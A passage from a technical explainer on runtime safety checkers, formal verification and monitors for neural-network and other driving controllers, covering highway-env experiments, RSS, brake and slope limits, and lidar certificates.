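|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 0 | 17.63 ± 0.21 | 996 | 5.44 ± 1.27 |
| With replacement | 0 | 16.72 ± 0.32 | 0 | 16.47 ± 0.05 |
| With a shield | 0 | 17.63 ± 0.21 | 0 | 16.47 ± 0.05 |

Every run began inside the invariant, so all 996 crashes were avoidable under the model. The check also tripled the mean reward in the braking traffic. In default traffic, replacement reduced the network's reward by about 5%, while the shield did not measurably reduce it.

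The car ahead braked in every run, so the 99.6% crash rate measures how the network handled the one situation the check was designed for, not how often such a network would crash on a real road.

The proof covers the three-case condition, the fallback and a model of two cars in one lane, but not the Python program that ran the check or the simulator that moved the cars. The evidence for those comes from the simulated runs, and 1,000 runs without a crash would still be consistent with a true crash rate of up to about 0.3%. The simulations are more useful for showing that the check worked as expected in a running program and reduced performance only slightly.

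### Why training had not taught the network to brake

In reinforcement learning, a network learns from the situations it encounters during training. Prebet and colleagues identified three things missing from the default simulator.

- Cars that follow the Intelligent Driver Model very rarely brake hard, so the network had almost no experience of an emergency stop ahead.
- The network's own car always braked at full strength in training, although the specification guaranteed only a weaker rate. With the running example's values, a car at 25 m/s would stop in 39 m at 8 m/s² but needs 62.5 m at 5 m/s².
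- The simulator seemed to start its runs from only a small part of the situations that the specification allowed.

A network can earn a high reward in such traffic without learning to keep a safe gap, because following closely doesn't lower the reward if the car ahead never stops suddenly. The default results therefore looked excellent, and more test runs of the same kind probably would have too.

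### Trying to prove the networks safe

The check can also serve as a specification for the network. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) introduced this method, in which a program searches in advance for any situation inside the invariant where the network would choose an action that fails the check. For the unrealistic car that sets its own velocity, the program looks for a position p > 0 at which the network picks a velocity v with p + Tv ≤ 0. If the program proves that no such position exists, the network needs no checker while the car drives.

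The real condition contains squares and products of speeds, which most network verifiers can't handle. Prebet and colleagues used NCubeV, which can handle them and can also list every region of inputs where the network breaks the specification.

For the first network, considering only two cars, the tool took 3.6 hours and returned 14,917 unsafe regions. An unsafe action doesn't always lead to a crash, since the car ahead may not brake, so the team started simulations from representative points in the regions. These simulations produced 538 crashes in default traffic, where the 1,000 random runs had produced none. The network's car could have avoided all 538 by braking. When the car ahead made an emergency stop, the number of crashes rose to 3,593.

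The team then changed the training so that 80% of the runs started inside the invariant and a car had a 15% chance of beginning an emergency stop in each control round. They simplified the task by assuming that the brakes always delivered 5 m/s². They also cut the network to two layers of 16 neurons, because verification time grows exponentially with the network's size.

In 1,000 runs behind a braking car without any checker, the new network had no crashes and a mean reward of 16.08. The team then ran the verifier again, this time with two to five cars.

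| | First network | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 2 × 256 | 2 × 16 |
| Crashes in 1,000 random runs behind a braking car | 996 | 0 |
| Verification time | 3.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Unsafe regions | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Crashes found from those regions, default traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes found from those regions, braking traffic | 3,593 | 8,713 |

The two columns show how little a clean record of 1,000 runs established. The random runs sampled the situations that the simulator tends to produce, while the verifier searched all the situations that the specification allows. The columns don't show whether retraining made the network safer overall, because the regions differ in size and the second search covered more cars and assumed different brakes.

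The result favours the checker over verification as a design choice, because the checker made even the first network safe within the model. Verification still found faults that ordinary testing had missed, so it is useful for diagnosis even when the proof fails.

### When the simulator and the specification disagree

The first mismatch was in the meaning of "brake". In the specification, braking always slows a moving car. The supplied networks instead used what Farama's documentation for the simulator calls meta-actions. These change a target speed, which a separate low-level controller then tries to reach. Prebet and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s. The "brake" command lowers the target to 15 m/s, so the car speeds up. The "faster" command can likewise slow a car that is above its target speed.

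This means the fallback may not brake, which breaks the safety argument at its most important point. The team switched to a setting in which the three actions set the acceleration directly, and trained new networks. That setting expects a minimum and a maximum acceleration, but it also accepts a list of actions and uses only the first two entries as the limits. If a programmer listed full braking, zero and full acceleration, the car's maximum acceleration would be zero.

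The team found another mismatch when it checked whether braking would have prevented the retrained network's crashes. In 181 cases in default traffic and 40 in braking traffic, the car crashed even when it braked as hard as it could from the start, which should have been impossible according to the proof.

The cause was the simulator's use of the Euler method, which calculates motion in short steps instead of continuously. In its simplest form, the method holds a car's speed constant during each step and updates it afterwards, so a braking car travels slightly too far. With ten steps a second, the follower in the running example would need 63.75 m to stop instead of 62.5 m, and the car ahead would need 26 m instead of 25 m. The required gap would therefore grow from 37.5 m to 37.75 m. A follower that started 37.6 m behind would be safe according to the proof but would crash in the simulation.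 With a hundred steps a second, the error in the required gap would shrink to 2.5 cm, and the follower would no longer crash.

Prebet and colleagues call these *Euler crashes*. They disappeared with finer steps, while almost all the crashes caused by the network remained. A guarded network would presumably have had the same Euler crashes from those starting points, since the checker could only have triggered the same braking. The 1,000 random runs evidently included no such cases.

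The simulator also sometimes produced speeds below zero or above the specified maximum. The shield was designed to stop intervening at such speeds because they lie outside the invariant, so the team had to widen the shield's speed limits to keep it working.

They concluded that highway-env, as supplied, is not a reliable basis for training safe driving networks. They also acknowledged that a mismatch doesn't show which side is wrong. They could have kept the target-speed commands and built a different model for the proof. The written specification justified their choice, but many projects don't have one.

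Researchers still use the simulator. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it to compare a learned driver with and without a run-time shield as traffic density changes. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield that enforces a fixed gap of 20 m at speeds of 20 to 29 m/s. With the running example's braking rates, two cars at 29 m/s would need 31.5 m between them even if the follower reacted instantly. A simulation in which traffic seldom brakes hard is unlikely to reveal that 20 m is too short.

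### An RSS enforcer on the same highway

Bombarda and colleagues worked on the same ABZ problem with a checker based on the RSS distance. They kept the supplied networks, including two adversarial ones trained with rewards for crashing. They ran each of 24 combinations of network, road and safety rules 50 times, for up to 100 simulated seconds per run.

The cars crashed in 210 of 400 runs without the checker and in one of 800 with it. The adversarial networks caused 200 of the 210 crashes, one in every run. The ordinary network never crashed on the single-lane road and crashed in 10 of 100 runs on the three-lane road. The reduction is therefore good evidence that the checker can restrain a hostile controller, but weaker evidence of how much safer it makes an ordinary one.

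The remaining crash happened on the three-lane road, with one decision a second. The checker received data on only the four nearest cars ahead, so if those were all in other lanes, the data left out the car directly in front. By the time that car appeared in the data, it was too late to stop. The same set-up had no crashes in 100 runs with two decisions a second. The more frequent checks left more time to react, but the data could still omit the car directly in front.

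The distance travelled depended greatly on the controller behind the checker. The most cautious rule required braking whenever the gap was too short for the worst case, with the follower at top speed and the car ahead stationary. Under this rule, with one decision a second, the ordinary network covered only 80 m in 100 seconds. Once the car ahead was out of sight, the checker switched off and the network slowed to a stop by itself. The adversarial network covered 1.34 km under the same rule because it always tried to accelerate.

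A less cautious rule required only the RSS distance for the current speeds. It overruled the adversarial network, which had been trained to crash, in 51% of its decisions, and the car travelled 1.47 km without crashing. The ordinary network travelled only 0.97 km without a checker. However, a passenger would find such frequent interventions unpleasant.

The two ABZ studies also differ in what they proved. Bombarda and colleagues used a model checker, a program that examines every possible state of a model, to verify that their rules trigger correctly. One such rule is that if the gap is no more than the RSS distance, the next command is "slower". They didn't prove that this command prevents a collision, and their evidence about collisions comes only from the simulations. This matters because "slower" appears to be one of the target-speed commands that can make a car accelerate.

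*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes shields tested in another traffic simulation, where a car approaches a crossing as another car arrives from the side. The shield's model divides distances into steps of 2 m and speeds into steps of 1 m/s, which gives about 1.15 million combinations for the two cars. The shields allowed for delays and prevented every collision in the tests, but they interfered for longer as the delays grew.

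### From highway traffic to physical cars

The highway experiments used simple physics close to the model in the proof. An earlier study, *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2019), tested how well a proved check works with more realistic motion. It used VeriPhy to guard a car in AirSim, a simulator with detailed vehicle physics. The car had to obey speed limits and stay within 1 m of a planned path of straight lines and arcs. Its controllers were hand-written programs, not neural networks, and human drivers provided a comparison.

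The car had no safety violations on any of the three courses. The check on proposed actions rejected at most 4.7% of the controllers' proposals. The other check, on whether the car had moved as the model allowed, failed much more often. For the best controller, it failed 4% of the time on a course with tight turns, 8% on a rectangular one and 66% on a fast course with wide curves, where the car averaged 29.5 m/s.

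When that check failed, the system braked, but the full guarantee no longer applied. The proof therefore covered only about a third of the driving on the fast course. For the rest, the evidence is a clean record in simulation. Bohrer and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, since more aggressive driving breaks the model's assumptions more often.

Tests on a physical vehicle are rarer. In *Verifying the Safety of an Autonomous Racing Car*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) verified a neural network that steers a small racing car, then tested it on the real car. Where the surroundings resembled the model used for verification, verification success correlated strongly with safe driving. They also described patterns of faults in the car's laser sensor that could help train more robust networks. The experiment had no run-time check, so it supports the use of such models more than it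 supports the checker.

### Repairing the network

If verification finds unsafe regions, engineers can try to correct the network only in those regions. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* presents ReachECO, a method that does this for networks that divide the possible inputs into a finite number of cells and give one fixed action for each cell. This structure allows a repair to change individual cells exactly.

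ReachECO calculates every state the car could reach, one control step at a time. If some of them are unsafe, it looks for a different action that avoids them. If no action at that step does, it goes back one step and tries again, because the action that made the collision unavoidable may have come well before it. Once it has found enough corrections, it combines them into a patch and repeats the calculation. It stops when the set of reachable states no longer grows and contains no unsafe states, which proves safety for an unlimited time.

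The team trained five cruise controllers, and ReachECO repaired and certified all of them. It took about 19 seconds on average when the team gave it only the rule against collisions, and about 2 seconds when they added the exact boundary beyond which braking can no longer prevent a crash. The braking-distance check also uses knowledge of this kind of boundary. With the boundary, ReachECO changed about 8% of the cells, while a method that retrained the same kind of network until it passed verification changed about 97%. The repairs raised the controllers' mean reward from 2,434 to 3,861.

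Another experiment resembles the highway result. A controller for a simple simulated car had shown no unsafe behaviour in 1,000 test runs, but the verifier found a possible violation after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the controller then passed. Test runs almost never reached some of the repaired cells. Those cells may have contained rare real faults, or the verifier may have flagged them wrongly, because it overestimates the set of reachable states.

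These proofs are narrower than the highway proof. The cruise-control model assumes that the car ahead holds a constant speed, so the certificate doesn't cover an emergency stop, the event that revealed the highway network's weakness. The method has also worked only on systems described by a few numbers, and its developers call scaling it up the most important remaining challenge. It is promising for correcting small controllers, but it can't yet replace a checker around a large driving network.

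Repair and run-time checking can also work together. In *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning*, Mitsch proposes using the unsafe regions that a verifier finds either to retrain the network or to mark where a run-time check must intervene. The check can also contribute to the training reward if it measures how far an action lies inside or outside the safety envelope, rather than only whether the action is safe. In the running example, at a gap of 52 m, coasting would have a margin of 2 m and accelerating at 2 m/s² a margin of −3.35 m. A network trained this way would lose reward for accelerating at that distance even if the car ahead never braked, so it could learn to keep a safe gap without first crashing.

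## What if the brakes or the road are worse than the model assumes?

A car can pass every check and still crash if its brakes deliver less than b, the minimum braking that the proof assumes, because every accepted action depends on the fallback achieving it. In the running example, a car travelling at 25 m/s coasts for half a second, 52 m behind a car that brakes at 8 m/s² from 20 m/s. The checker accepts this because it assumes that b is 5 m/s². The table shows the results if the follower's real braking is weaker.

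| Follower's road | Real braking | Stopping distance from 25 m/s | Result in the running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level, good grip | 5 m/s² | 62.5 m | Stops with 2 m to spare |
| 5% downhill | 4.51 m/s² | 69.3 m | Hits the car ahead at 6.6 m/s |
| Level, poor grip | 3 m/s² | 104.2 m | Hits the car ahead at 15.4 m/s |

On the downhill road, gravity accelerates the car forward at about 0.49 m/s², and the brakes have to cancel this before they can slow the car.

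Poor grip is much less dangerous if it affects both cars. If neither car can brake harder than 3 m/s², the follower brakes for 104.2 m before stopping and the car ahead for 66.7 m. The difference is 37.5 m, and adding the 12.5 m of coasting gives a required gap of 50 m, the same as on the good road. The crash in the last row happens because the car ahead has better grip than the follower.

Brake regulations are a starting point for choosing b. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 13-H* (2023) governs the approval of passenger-car brakes. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R13-H and UN R78 comparison*, the regulation's dry-road test from 100 km/h requires an average deceleration of 6.43 m/s² once the brakes have taken full effect. A worn car on a wet road may not brake that hard, so a guaranteed value of b has to be lower.

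### What limits a car's braking

Besides correcting the RSS formula, Koopman and colleagues examined what determines the braking values that go into it. The tyres can push against the road only as hard as friction allows. On a level road, this limits deceleration to μg, where μ is the coefficient of friction between tyre and road and g is 9.81 m/s². On a downhill slope at angle θ, the car presses less firmly on the road and gravity pulls it forward, so the limit becomes

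g(μ cos θ − sin θ)

With a friction coefficient μ of 0.3, a car can brake at 2.9 m/s² on a level road but only 2.4 m/s² on a 5% descent. If μ is smaller than tan θ, where θ is the angle of the descent, the car keeps sliding however good its brakes are.

Bends also reduce the braking available, because the tyres need some of their grip to turn the car. Suppose the tyres can provide 5 m/s² in total and turning uses 3 m/s². The two forces act at right angles, so 4 m/s² remains for braking. More becomes available as the car slows and needs less grip to turn.

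The car's own condition also affects braking. Koopman and colleagues list overheated or wet brakes, cold tyres, worn tread, damaged brake parts and interactions with the stability control. Some of these can change during a stop, for example when the car drives through a puddle or its brakes overheat. The road can change as well. In snow, the car ahead may brake on a cleared tyre track while the follower, slightly to one side, is on ice.

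The limit on the car ahead, B, is equally uncertain. That car's owner may have fitted better brakes or tyres. Some tyre materials have a μ above 1, so a rigorous proof can't assume that nobody brakes harder than 1 g unless something restricts the tyres people fit. And if the car ahead hits a fallen boulder, it can stop faster than any brakes would allow.

### The extended formula

These variations can give the follower stronger brakes than the car ahead, contrary to the usual assumption. For that case, Koopman and colleagues proposed an extended formula that uses the larger of the ordinary RSS gap and the distance the follower gains on the car ahead before their speeds match.

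Suppose both cars travel at 25 m/s, the follower can brake at 8 m/s², and the car ahead is on ice that limits it to 3 m/s². With a response time of 0.5 s and A = 0.3 g, the original formula gives a gap of zero because the car ahead would slide farther than the follower needs to stop. The extended formula gives 1.6 m. The follower closes about 0.7 m before it brakes and 0.9 m while braking, until the two speeds match.

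### Why not assume the worst everywhere?

A designer could choose the lowest b and the highest B that any road or vehicle might produce. Koopman and colleagues calculated that two cars travelling at 25 m/s would then need a gap of more than half a kilometre if the follower were on ice and the car ahead were on a good surface. People would be unlikely to use a car that kept this distance on a dry road, and other drivers would keep moving into the gap.

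Even that gap wouldn't prevent every collision. In one of their examples, a car starts down a steep valley on dry road, meets ice halfway and slides to the bottom. The car ahead has already slid through and up the other side, and it now slides back into the car behind. RSS assumes the car ahead doesn't roll backwards, so a longer following distance doesn't restore the guarantee.

One proposal is to limit the conditions that each set of numbers has to cover. Engineers already define an *operational design domain* (ODD) for an automated vehicle, meaning the conditions in which it is designed to drive. Koopman and colleagues propose dividing this into many smaller domains, called micro-ODDs. One might cover a flat, dry motorway at 54 to 56 mph, and another icy hills. Each has its own limits on b and B, its own proof and its own physical test of the calculated worst case. The car changes domain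 as its surroundings change.

The proof for each domain then holds only if the car has chosen the right domain. The team suggests that the car choose using weather reports, maps and signals from other vehicles, and that it occasionally brake lightly to check that the brakes still work. A car could also start with one very cautious domain, such as driving below 20 km/h almost everywhere, and gain faster ones as engineers validate them.

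This seems the right way to keep the numbers realistic, but changing domains is risky. At 52 m on the good road, the car in the running example has 14.5 m more than it needs to be safely behind. If it enters an icy domain where b is 3 m/s² and B is still 8 m/s², it needs 79.2 m. No action can add the missing 27 m at once, so the car has to slow down before it reaches the ice. Koopman and colleagues recommend this for bridges in near-freezing weather, which ice over before the rest of the road, but they left a full mathematical treatment of the transitions to later work.

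In a simulation in *Policy Library CBF* (2026), a car detects a patch of black ice near some obstacles only when it drives onto it. The friction coefficient μ is 0.25 on the ice and 1 on the rest of the road. From 25 m/s, a car needs about 32 m to stop on the good surface and 127 m on the ice. If an obstacle is on or beyond the ice, braking alone may no longer be a safe fallback by the time the car detects the lower friction.

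*VLM-CASE* adjusts b continuously instead of using separate domains. It uses a vision-language model to identify the road surface, then sets b to μg or the brakes' mechanical limit, whichever is lower. The physics is sound, but the guarantee now depends on the vision-language model recognising slippery surfaces such as ice.

### Putting slope and brakes into the proof

Slopes are easier to handle than ice because maps record them. Kabra, Mitsch and Platzer, in *Verified Train Controllers for the Federal Railroad Administration Train Kinematics Model*, proved a controller safe for freight trains on sloping and curved track. Safe here means that the train stops before the end of its *movement authority*, the stretch of track it has permission to use. Their model includes air resistance, friction in curves and brakes that take time to build up force.

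The proof has to hold for every permitted track, so it treats the slope as an unknown function of position. It assumes only that the slope never changes the train's acceleration by more than a fixed amount m. The first version of the controller lets the train drive freely if the distance left is greater than

vT + ½(A + m)T² + (v + (A + m)T)²/(2(b − m))

This is the stopping part of the car-following check, with gravity added to the maximum acceleration and subtracted from the braking. It requires b to be greater than m, because otherwise the train couldn't stop on the steepest slope.

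The same change works for a car. With slopes of up to 5%, m is 0.49 m/s². If the controller commands the car in the running example to coast, the car may speed up slightly and then brake at only 4.51 m/s². The car ahead might be climbing and so stop sooner. Allowing for both raises the required gap from 50 m to 59.7 m.

Assuming the steepest slope everywhere makes a train brake too early on flat track, so the second version uses the slope at the train's current position and a limit on how quickly the slope can change along the track. This is circular, because how much the slope can change depends on the train's speed, which depends on the slope. Kabra and colleagues first calculated the highest possible speed from the steepest slope. They used it to limit the change in slope over the next cycle, then used that limit to calculate a lower, more accurate speed. They still assumed the steepest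 slope when calculating the final braking distance.

Air brakes on a freight train act gradually because the change in pressure has to travel along the brake pipe. The first two versions of the controller ignore the air brakes, which is safe but wasteful because it overestimates the stopping distance. A third version counts the distance covered while the brakes' force builds up, plus the distance covered at full force. A fourth also accounts for air resistance. The exact solution then contains tangents, which the prover's algebra solver can't handle in general, so this version uses a simpler approximation. The approximation is guaranteed not to underestimate the stopping distance only while the train has enough power to overcome resistance and gain speed. Otherwise, the controller uses an earlier, more cautious estimate.

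In one simulation, a loaded 75-car train traveled at 60 mph through a dip in the track toward a point it was not allowed to pass. An older algorithm with a large safety margin stopped it 616 m short, and the verified controller stopped it 101 m short. Without the margin, the older algorithm let the train overshoot by 2.7 m. That algorithm calculated the stopping distance in small time steps, which could make the result too long or too short depending on the track. A more detailed proof can therefore allow a smaller margin while also reducing the risk of overshooting.

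The proof relies on a model in which no force depends on how slippery the rails are, so b has to be low enough to cover slippery rails. It also assumes that the locomotives can hold the train still on the steepest slope. In another simulation, the locomotives were too weak to do this, and a stationary train on a 3% descent began to roll before its air brakes had built up enough force. The train was too close to the end of its authority to stop before reaching it.

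### Comparing the vehicle's motion with the model

No model describes a vehicle perfectly, so Mitsch and Platzer designed two checks in addition to the one on proposed actions. The first, the *model monitor*, tests whether the verified model allows the change between the last two measurements of the vehicle. Suppose the car in the running example brakes for half a second from 25 m/s. With b = 5 m/s², its speed should fall to 22.5 m/s or less. If the sensors report 23.5 m/s, the brakes have delivered only 3 m/s², and the monitor triggers the fallback.

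Mitsch and Platzer proved that if the vehicle starts in a safe state and every pair of consecutive measurements passes the monitor's check, the vehicle is still safe at the latest measurement. If the check required measurements to match the model exactly, it would fail constantly, because clocks drift, sensors are imprecise and motors don't follow commands perfectly. So engineers have to include the expected errors in the model before they prove it safe. If the monitor still fails often, they should revise the model.

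A simulated water tank shows why checking commands isn't enough. The tank's maximum level is 1, and its controller acts every 2 seconds. At 4 seconds the controller commands too much water, and the check on proposed actions blocks the command. At 12 seconds a disturbance adds an extra flow of 0.05. The check can't detect this because the controller's command is safe. The model monitor detects it at 14 seconds and triggers the fallback, which drains the tank in time.

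The tank stayed safe because the disturbance was small. A model monitor detects a problem only after it has affected the vehicle, which is a serious weakness when the brakes are poor. While a car coasts or accelerates, its motion gives no evidence of how well it can brake. In the running example, the monitor would detect the ice only once the car was braking, when no better fallback would be available. The occasional brake test that Koopman and colleagues suggest is therefore more valuable than it may seem.

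### Allowing for deviations in advance

The second check is the *prediction monitor*, which acts before a deviation occurs. Engineers state a limit δ on how far the real rates of change may differ from those in the model. The monitor then tests whether any deviation within that limit could break the invariant before the next decision. If one could, the fallback takes over. In dL, the test has the form

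⟨control⟩ (the proposed values match ∧ [motion within δ of the model, for up to T] invariant)

The angle brackets require the verified controller to allow the proposal, and the square brackets require the invariant to hold after every possible disturbed motion.

For the water tank, this lowers the permitted flow by δ. If the level is 0.8 and the next decision is up to 2 seconds away, the ordinary check allows a flow of 0.1. With δ = 0.05, the prediction monitor allows only 0.05, so the level can't exceed 1 even if the disturbance lasts the full 2 seconds.

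A similar calculation works for the car at 52 m. If its real acceleration might exceed the command by 0.5 m/s², coasting needs a gap of 51.3 m and passes. If the difference might be 1 m/s², coasting needs 52.65 m and fails. These figures cover a deviation only until the next decision, because the invariant still assumes that the car can then brake at b. A slope that lasts for the whole stop must be included in b, as in the train proof. Mitsch and Platzer evaluated the prediction monitor only on the water tank, not on cars.

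A braking-distance check can guarantee safety only if there is a limit on how much the vehicle's motion can differ from the model. Sensors measure the vehicle only at certain moments. Without a limit, the vehicle could cross any gap before the next measurement, whatever command it received at the previous one.

From 25 m/s, a car needs 312.5 m to stop if it brakes at 1 m/s², and 625 m at 0.5 m/s². The distance grows without limit as the braking approaches zero, so no following distance is long enough for a car that might lose its brakes completely. Engineers have to rule out complete brake failure with evidence from outside the proof, such as tests of how often the brakes and their backups fail.

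### When the brakes are about to fail

Some failures give a warning, and a car can use the remaining time to stop. Hoffmann, Fröhlich and colleagues (2026) adapted RSS to do this in *Safe and Protected*. They focused on devices that protect a vehicle by switching parts of it off, such as an electric car's battery management system, which may disconnect the power if a cell overheats or its voltage rises too far. They treat such a shutdown as a possible loss of braking, steering and acceleration.

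Some of these devices wait for a fixed time before they act, which gives a natural countdown. For others, engineers can prepare a table of likely times, or software can forecast when a temperature or voltage will cross its limit. Let τ be the time left. A car braking at b needs v/b seconds to stop, so the ordinary RSS response is enough if τ is at least that long. Otherwise, the car must brake at

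v/τ

or harder. At 25 m/s with b = 5 m/s², stopping takes 5 seconds. If the brakes will fail in 4 seconds, the car must brake at 6.25 m/s². If they will fail in 2 seconds, it would need 12.5 m/s². This exceeds the 8 m/s² limit in the running example, so the car would have to steer out of danger instead.

A car that isn't yet in danger can briefly delay hard braking, but it must keep enough time for a full stop. With 3.5 seconds left, for example, it could brake at 2 m/s² for half a second, slowing to 24 m/s, and then stop in the remaining 3 seconds at 8 m/s². The gentle start limits the disruption if the forecast is a false alarm.

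Hoffmann and colleagues extended the RSS proof to cover these responses, assuming that all cars follow RSS and that the warning comes in time. Their proof also allows braking up to the car's maximum, which is less safe to rely on than b. If b is the only deceleration the car can always achieve, a plan that needs 6.25 or 8 m/s² may fail on a wet road.

The team tested the method in CARLA, a driving simulator, with a battery fault that was forecast one second before the shutdown. The adapted car stopped in its lane before the power failed. The car with ordinary RSS had begun to overtake and was out of its lane when the shutdown came. But the simulated shutdown locked the wheels, so the test didn't show what happens to a car that keeps rolling without brakes. The checks used less than 1% of the computer's capacity.

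In a separate simulation, the warning came two seconds into an overtaking manoeuvre, again with one second left before the failure, and the car stopped without hitting oncoming traffic. The car started the manoeuvre at 10 m/s and accelerated at 3.5 m/s². If it kept accelerating at that rate until the warning, it reached 17 m/s, and stopping before the failure would have required a deceleration of 17 m/s². The strongest modern brakes can achieve about 12 m/s². When the warning came half a second earlier, the car could steer back into its own lane before the failure.

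## How can the checker trust what it is told about the road ahead?

Two of the numbers used in the braking-distance check, the gap and the speed of the car ahead, come from the car's perception software, which may itself be a large neural network. Suppose the car in the running example is 52 m behind another car. The perception software misses that car and reports the next one, which is 150 m away and also travelling at 20 m/s. The controller proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s², which needs a gap of 55.35 m. The checker calculates this correctly and accepts the action based on the reported gap of 150 m, but the car may crash because the actual gap is only 52 m.

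*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) examines four fatal crashes of cars under automated control, all with public investigation reports. In three of them, the software failed to detect a truck, a white trailer or the cushion in front of a crash barrier. In the fourth, it kept changing its classification of a pedestrian and ended up ignoring the person. Missed obstacles weren't necessarily the legal or technical cause of these crashes, but a braking-distance check that relied on the same perception software would not have prevented them.

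### Errors with a known limit

Small measurement errors are easy to allow for, because the checker can assume the worst values that fit the readings. Suppose the measured gap may be wrong by up to 1 m and each speed by up to 0.5 m/s. If the readings are 25 and 20 m/s, the checker assumes that the follower is travelling at 25.5 m/s, that the car ahead is travelling at 19.5 m/s, and that the gap is 1 m shorter than measured. To coast for half a second, the car then needs a measured gap of

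12.75 + 65.03 − 23.77 + 1 ≈ 55 m

instead of 50 m. The possible error in the follower's own speed adds 2.8 m, the error in the other car's speed adds 1.2 m, and the error in the gap adds 1 m.

| Proposal | Gap needed, exact readings | Gap needed, uncertain readings | Verdict at a measured 52 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate, a = 2 | 55.35 m | 60.5 m | Reject |
| Coast, a = 0 | 50.0 m | 55.0 m | Reject |
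| Brake gently, a = −2 | 44.85 m | 49.8 m | Accept |
| Brake at b, a = −5 | 37.5 m | 42.3 m | Accept |

*Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) extends ModelPlex, the authors' method for deriving run-time checks from a proved model, to sensors with a known error limit. The controller must choose an action that is safe for every possible true value within that limit. The model monitor, which compares the vehicle's motion with the model, uses a weaker test and passes two successive measurements if at least one pair of true values could have produced them under the model.

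That weaker test can miss a gradual departure from the model. Suppose that, in the model, the car ahead holds a constant speed, and successive readings are 20, 20.6 and 21.2 m/s. With errors of up to 0.5 m/s, two readings of the same speed can differ by up to 1 m/s, so each neighbouring pair passes. But no constant speed fits all three readings, because the first means a speed of at most 20.5 m/s and the third a speed of at least 20.7. Mitsch and Platzer therefore added a running estimate, which keeps only the values that fit all the readings so far. It detects the drift, and it usually narrows the uncertainty as more readings arrive.

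In simulations with random disturbances, the monitors classified every step correctly when the sensors were perfect. With uncertain sensors on the water tank, 94% of the steps that the monitor passed actually fit the model. Some mistakes are unavoidable, since an inaccurate sensor can hide a small deviation.

The safety theorem assumes "non-faulty sensors", whose readings are always within a known distance of the truth. Mitsch and Platzer leave other software to detect faulty sensors and correct outliers. A missed car doesn't fit this assumption, because the error is too large to allow for in practice. In the opening example the reported gap was wrong by 98 m, and adding 98 m to every following distance would make the car useless in traffic.

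### Making the controller supply evidence

*Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) proposes that the checker require evidence that the road is clear. With each proposed action, the main software must send a *certificate* containing raw sensor readings that show the action is safe. The sensor signs its readings cryptographically, so the software can select readings but can't alter or invent them. The checker tests whether the selected readings support the action. As in Sha's sorting example, checking an answer takes a much simpler program than finding one.

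Their main example uses lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser beams. A reflection from 80 m away is physical evidence that nothing blocked the beam for those 80 m. The checker applies three tests to the readings in the certificate:

- **Distance:** none is closer than the car's stopping distance.
- **Spread:** together they reach both sides of the lane and cover the required height.
- **Density:** neighbouring readings are no further apart than a set limit.

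Suppose the density limit is 20 cm in both directions. An obstacle wider and taller than that must have blocked at least one beam, and the reading from that beam is too close to pass the distance test. If the main software leaves the reading out, it creates a hole wider than 20 cm and the certificate fails the density test. The software therefore can't hide the obstacle, even if it has a bug or an attacker controls it.

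The team tested this on a one-tenth-scale model racing car, dropping confetti in front of it to imitate snow. The main software filtered out the confetti, which it identified as points with few neighbours, and the checker accepted the certificate because the remaining points were dense enough. The team then used plastic cables to imitate fallen branches and altered the main software to wrongly filter them out too. The checker rejected that certificate. These tests demonstrated that the idea works on real sensor data but did not measure how often it fails.

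The checker had 32 lines of code, and the software that built the certificate had 2,162. Two general-purpose libraries made up 2,064 of those, so the team wrote only about three times as much code for the certificate software as for the checker. But a checker that used the same snow filter would also have to rely on the libraries.

Jackson and colleagues proved by hand that the 32 lines carry out the three tests as specified. They also proved that a certificate that passes the tests rules out an obstacle above the size limit. The main step is a lemma that if neighbouring points on a line are at most a distance δ apart, any segment longer than δ contains at least one of them. Z3, an automated solver, confirmed the lemma for every number of points from 3 to 99. The proof assumes that the sensor and the brakes work correctly, and it doesn't cover the Python system that ran the code.

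The lidar version didn't include the signatures, although the guarantee against a malicious controller depends on them. When the team timed signing, a shared-secret method signed and verified 100 readings in 1.4 milliseconds. RSA, a common public-key method, took 506 milliseconds, about a whole control cycle in the running example.

### What a certificate can't show

The lidar certificate shows only the size and position of obstacles. It can't distinguish a paper bag from a rock, and it can miss a tall pole that is narrower than the density limit. It also shows the road at a single moment, so it contains no evidence about the speed of the car ahead. The published version requires the road to be clear for the whole stopping distance, which is 75 m for the coasting car in the running example. The checker would therefore reject a certificate that shows another car 52 m ahead, even though the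 braking-distance check allows coasting at that distance.

Combining the two methods would require evidence of the other car's speed, probably from several lidar scans. Jackson and colleagues suggest adding RSS rules to certificates and accumulating evidence over time, but did neither.

Lane markings are harder to check because a painted line is a convention and not a physical obstacle. For a lane-marking certificate, the main software proposes two lane lines and supplies the camera image. The checker tests whether the lines are parallel and the right distance apart, and whether they match bright edges in the image. On recorded drives with openpilot, an open-source driving system, the checker caught several errors in the proposed lines, but it also rejected some correct lines because the paint had faded or other cars hid them. Each check took about 0.18 seconds on a laptop, during which time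 a car at 25 m/s travels 4.5 m.

A further version used lidar to test whether the lane lines were on the ground. The team had in mind a video of a Tesla that steered towards a concrete barrier, apparently because its software mistook a band of reflected sunlight for a lane line. They imitated this by putting tape on a raised platform. The tape looked like a normal lane line to the camera, but the checker rejected it. However, the software that located the ground had to be trusted, because the certificate contained no evidence for its result.

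### Is a conventional checker really not enough?

A simpler alternative is to give the checker its own basic perception software. Jackson and colleagues rejected this because a checker for a car needs three properties that they believe conflict. It must be *verifiable* (simple enough to prove correct), *tolerant* (it doesn't brake for no reason) and *sensitive* (it prevents collisions in a wide range of ordinary conditions). They argue that a checker can be tolerant and sensitive only if its perception is too sophisticated for anyone to verify.

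For example, a simple checker might brake when 10% of the lidar points are closer than the stopping distance, but it could miss a motorcycle that takes up less than 10% of the view. Lowering the threshold would make the car brake for snowflakes. A checker that could tell snowflakes from motorcycles would avoid both errors, but it would need a complicated filter.

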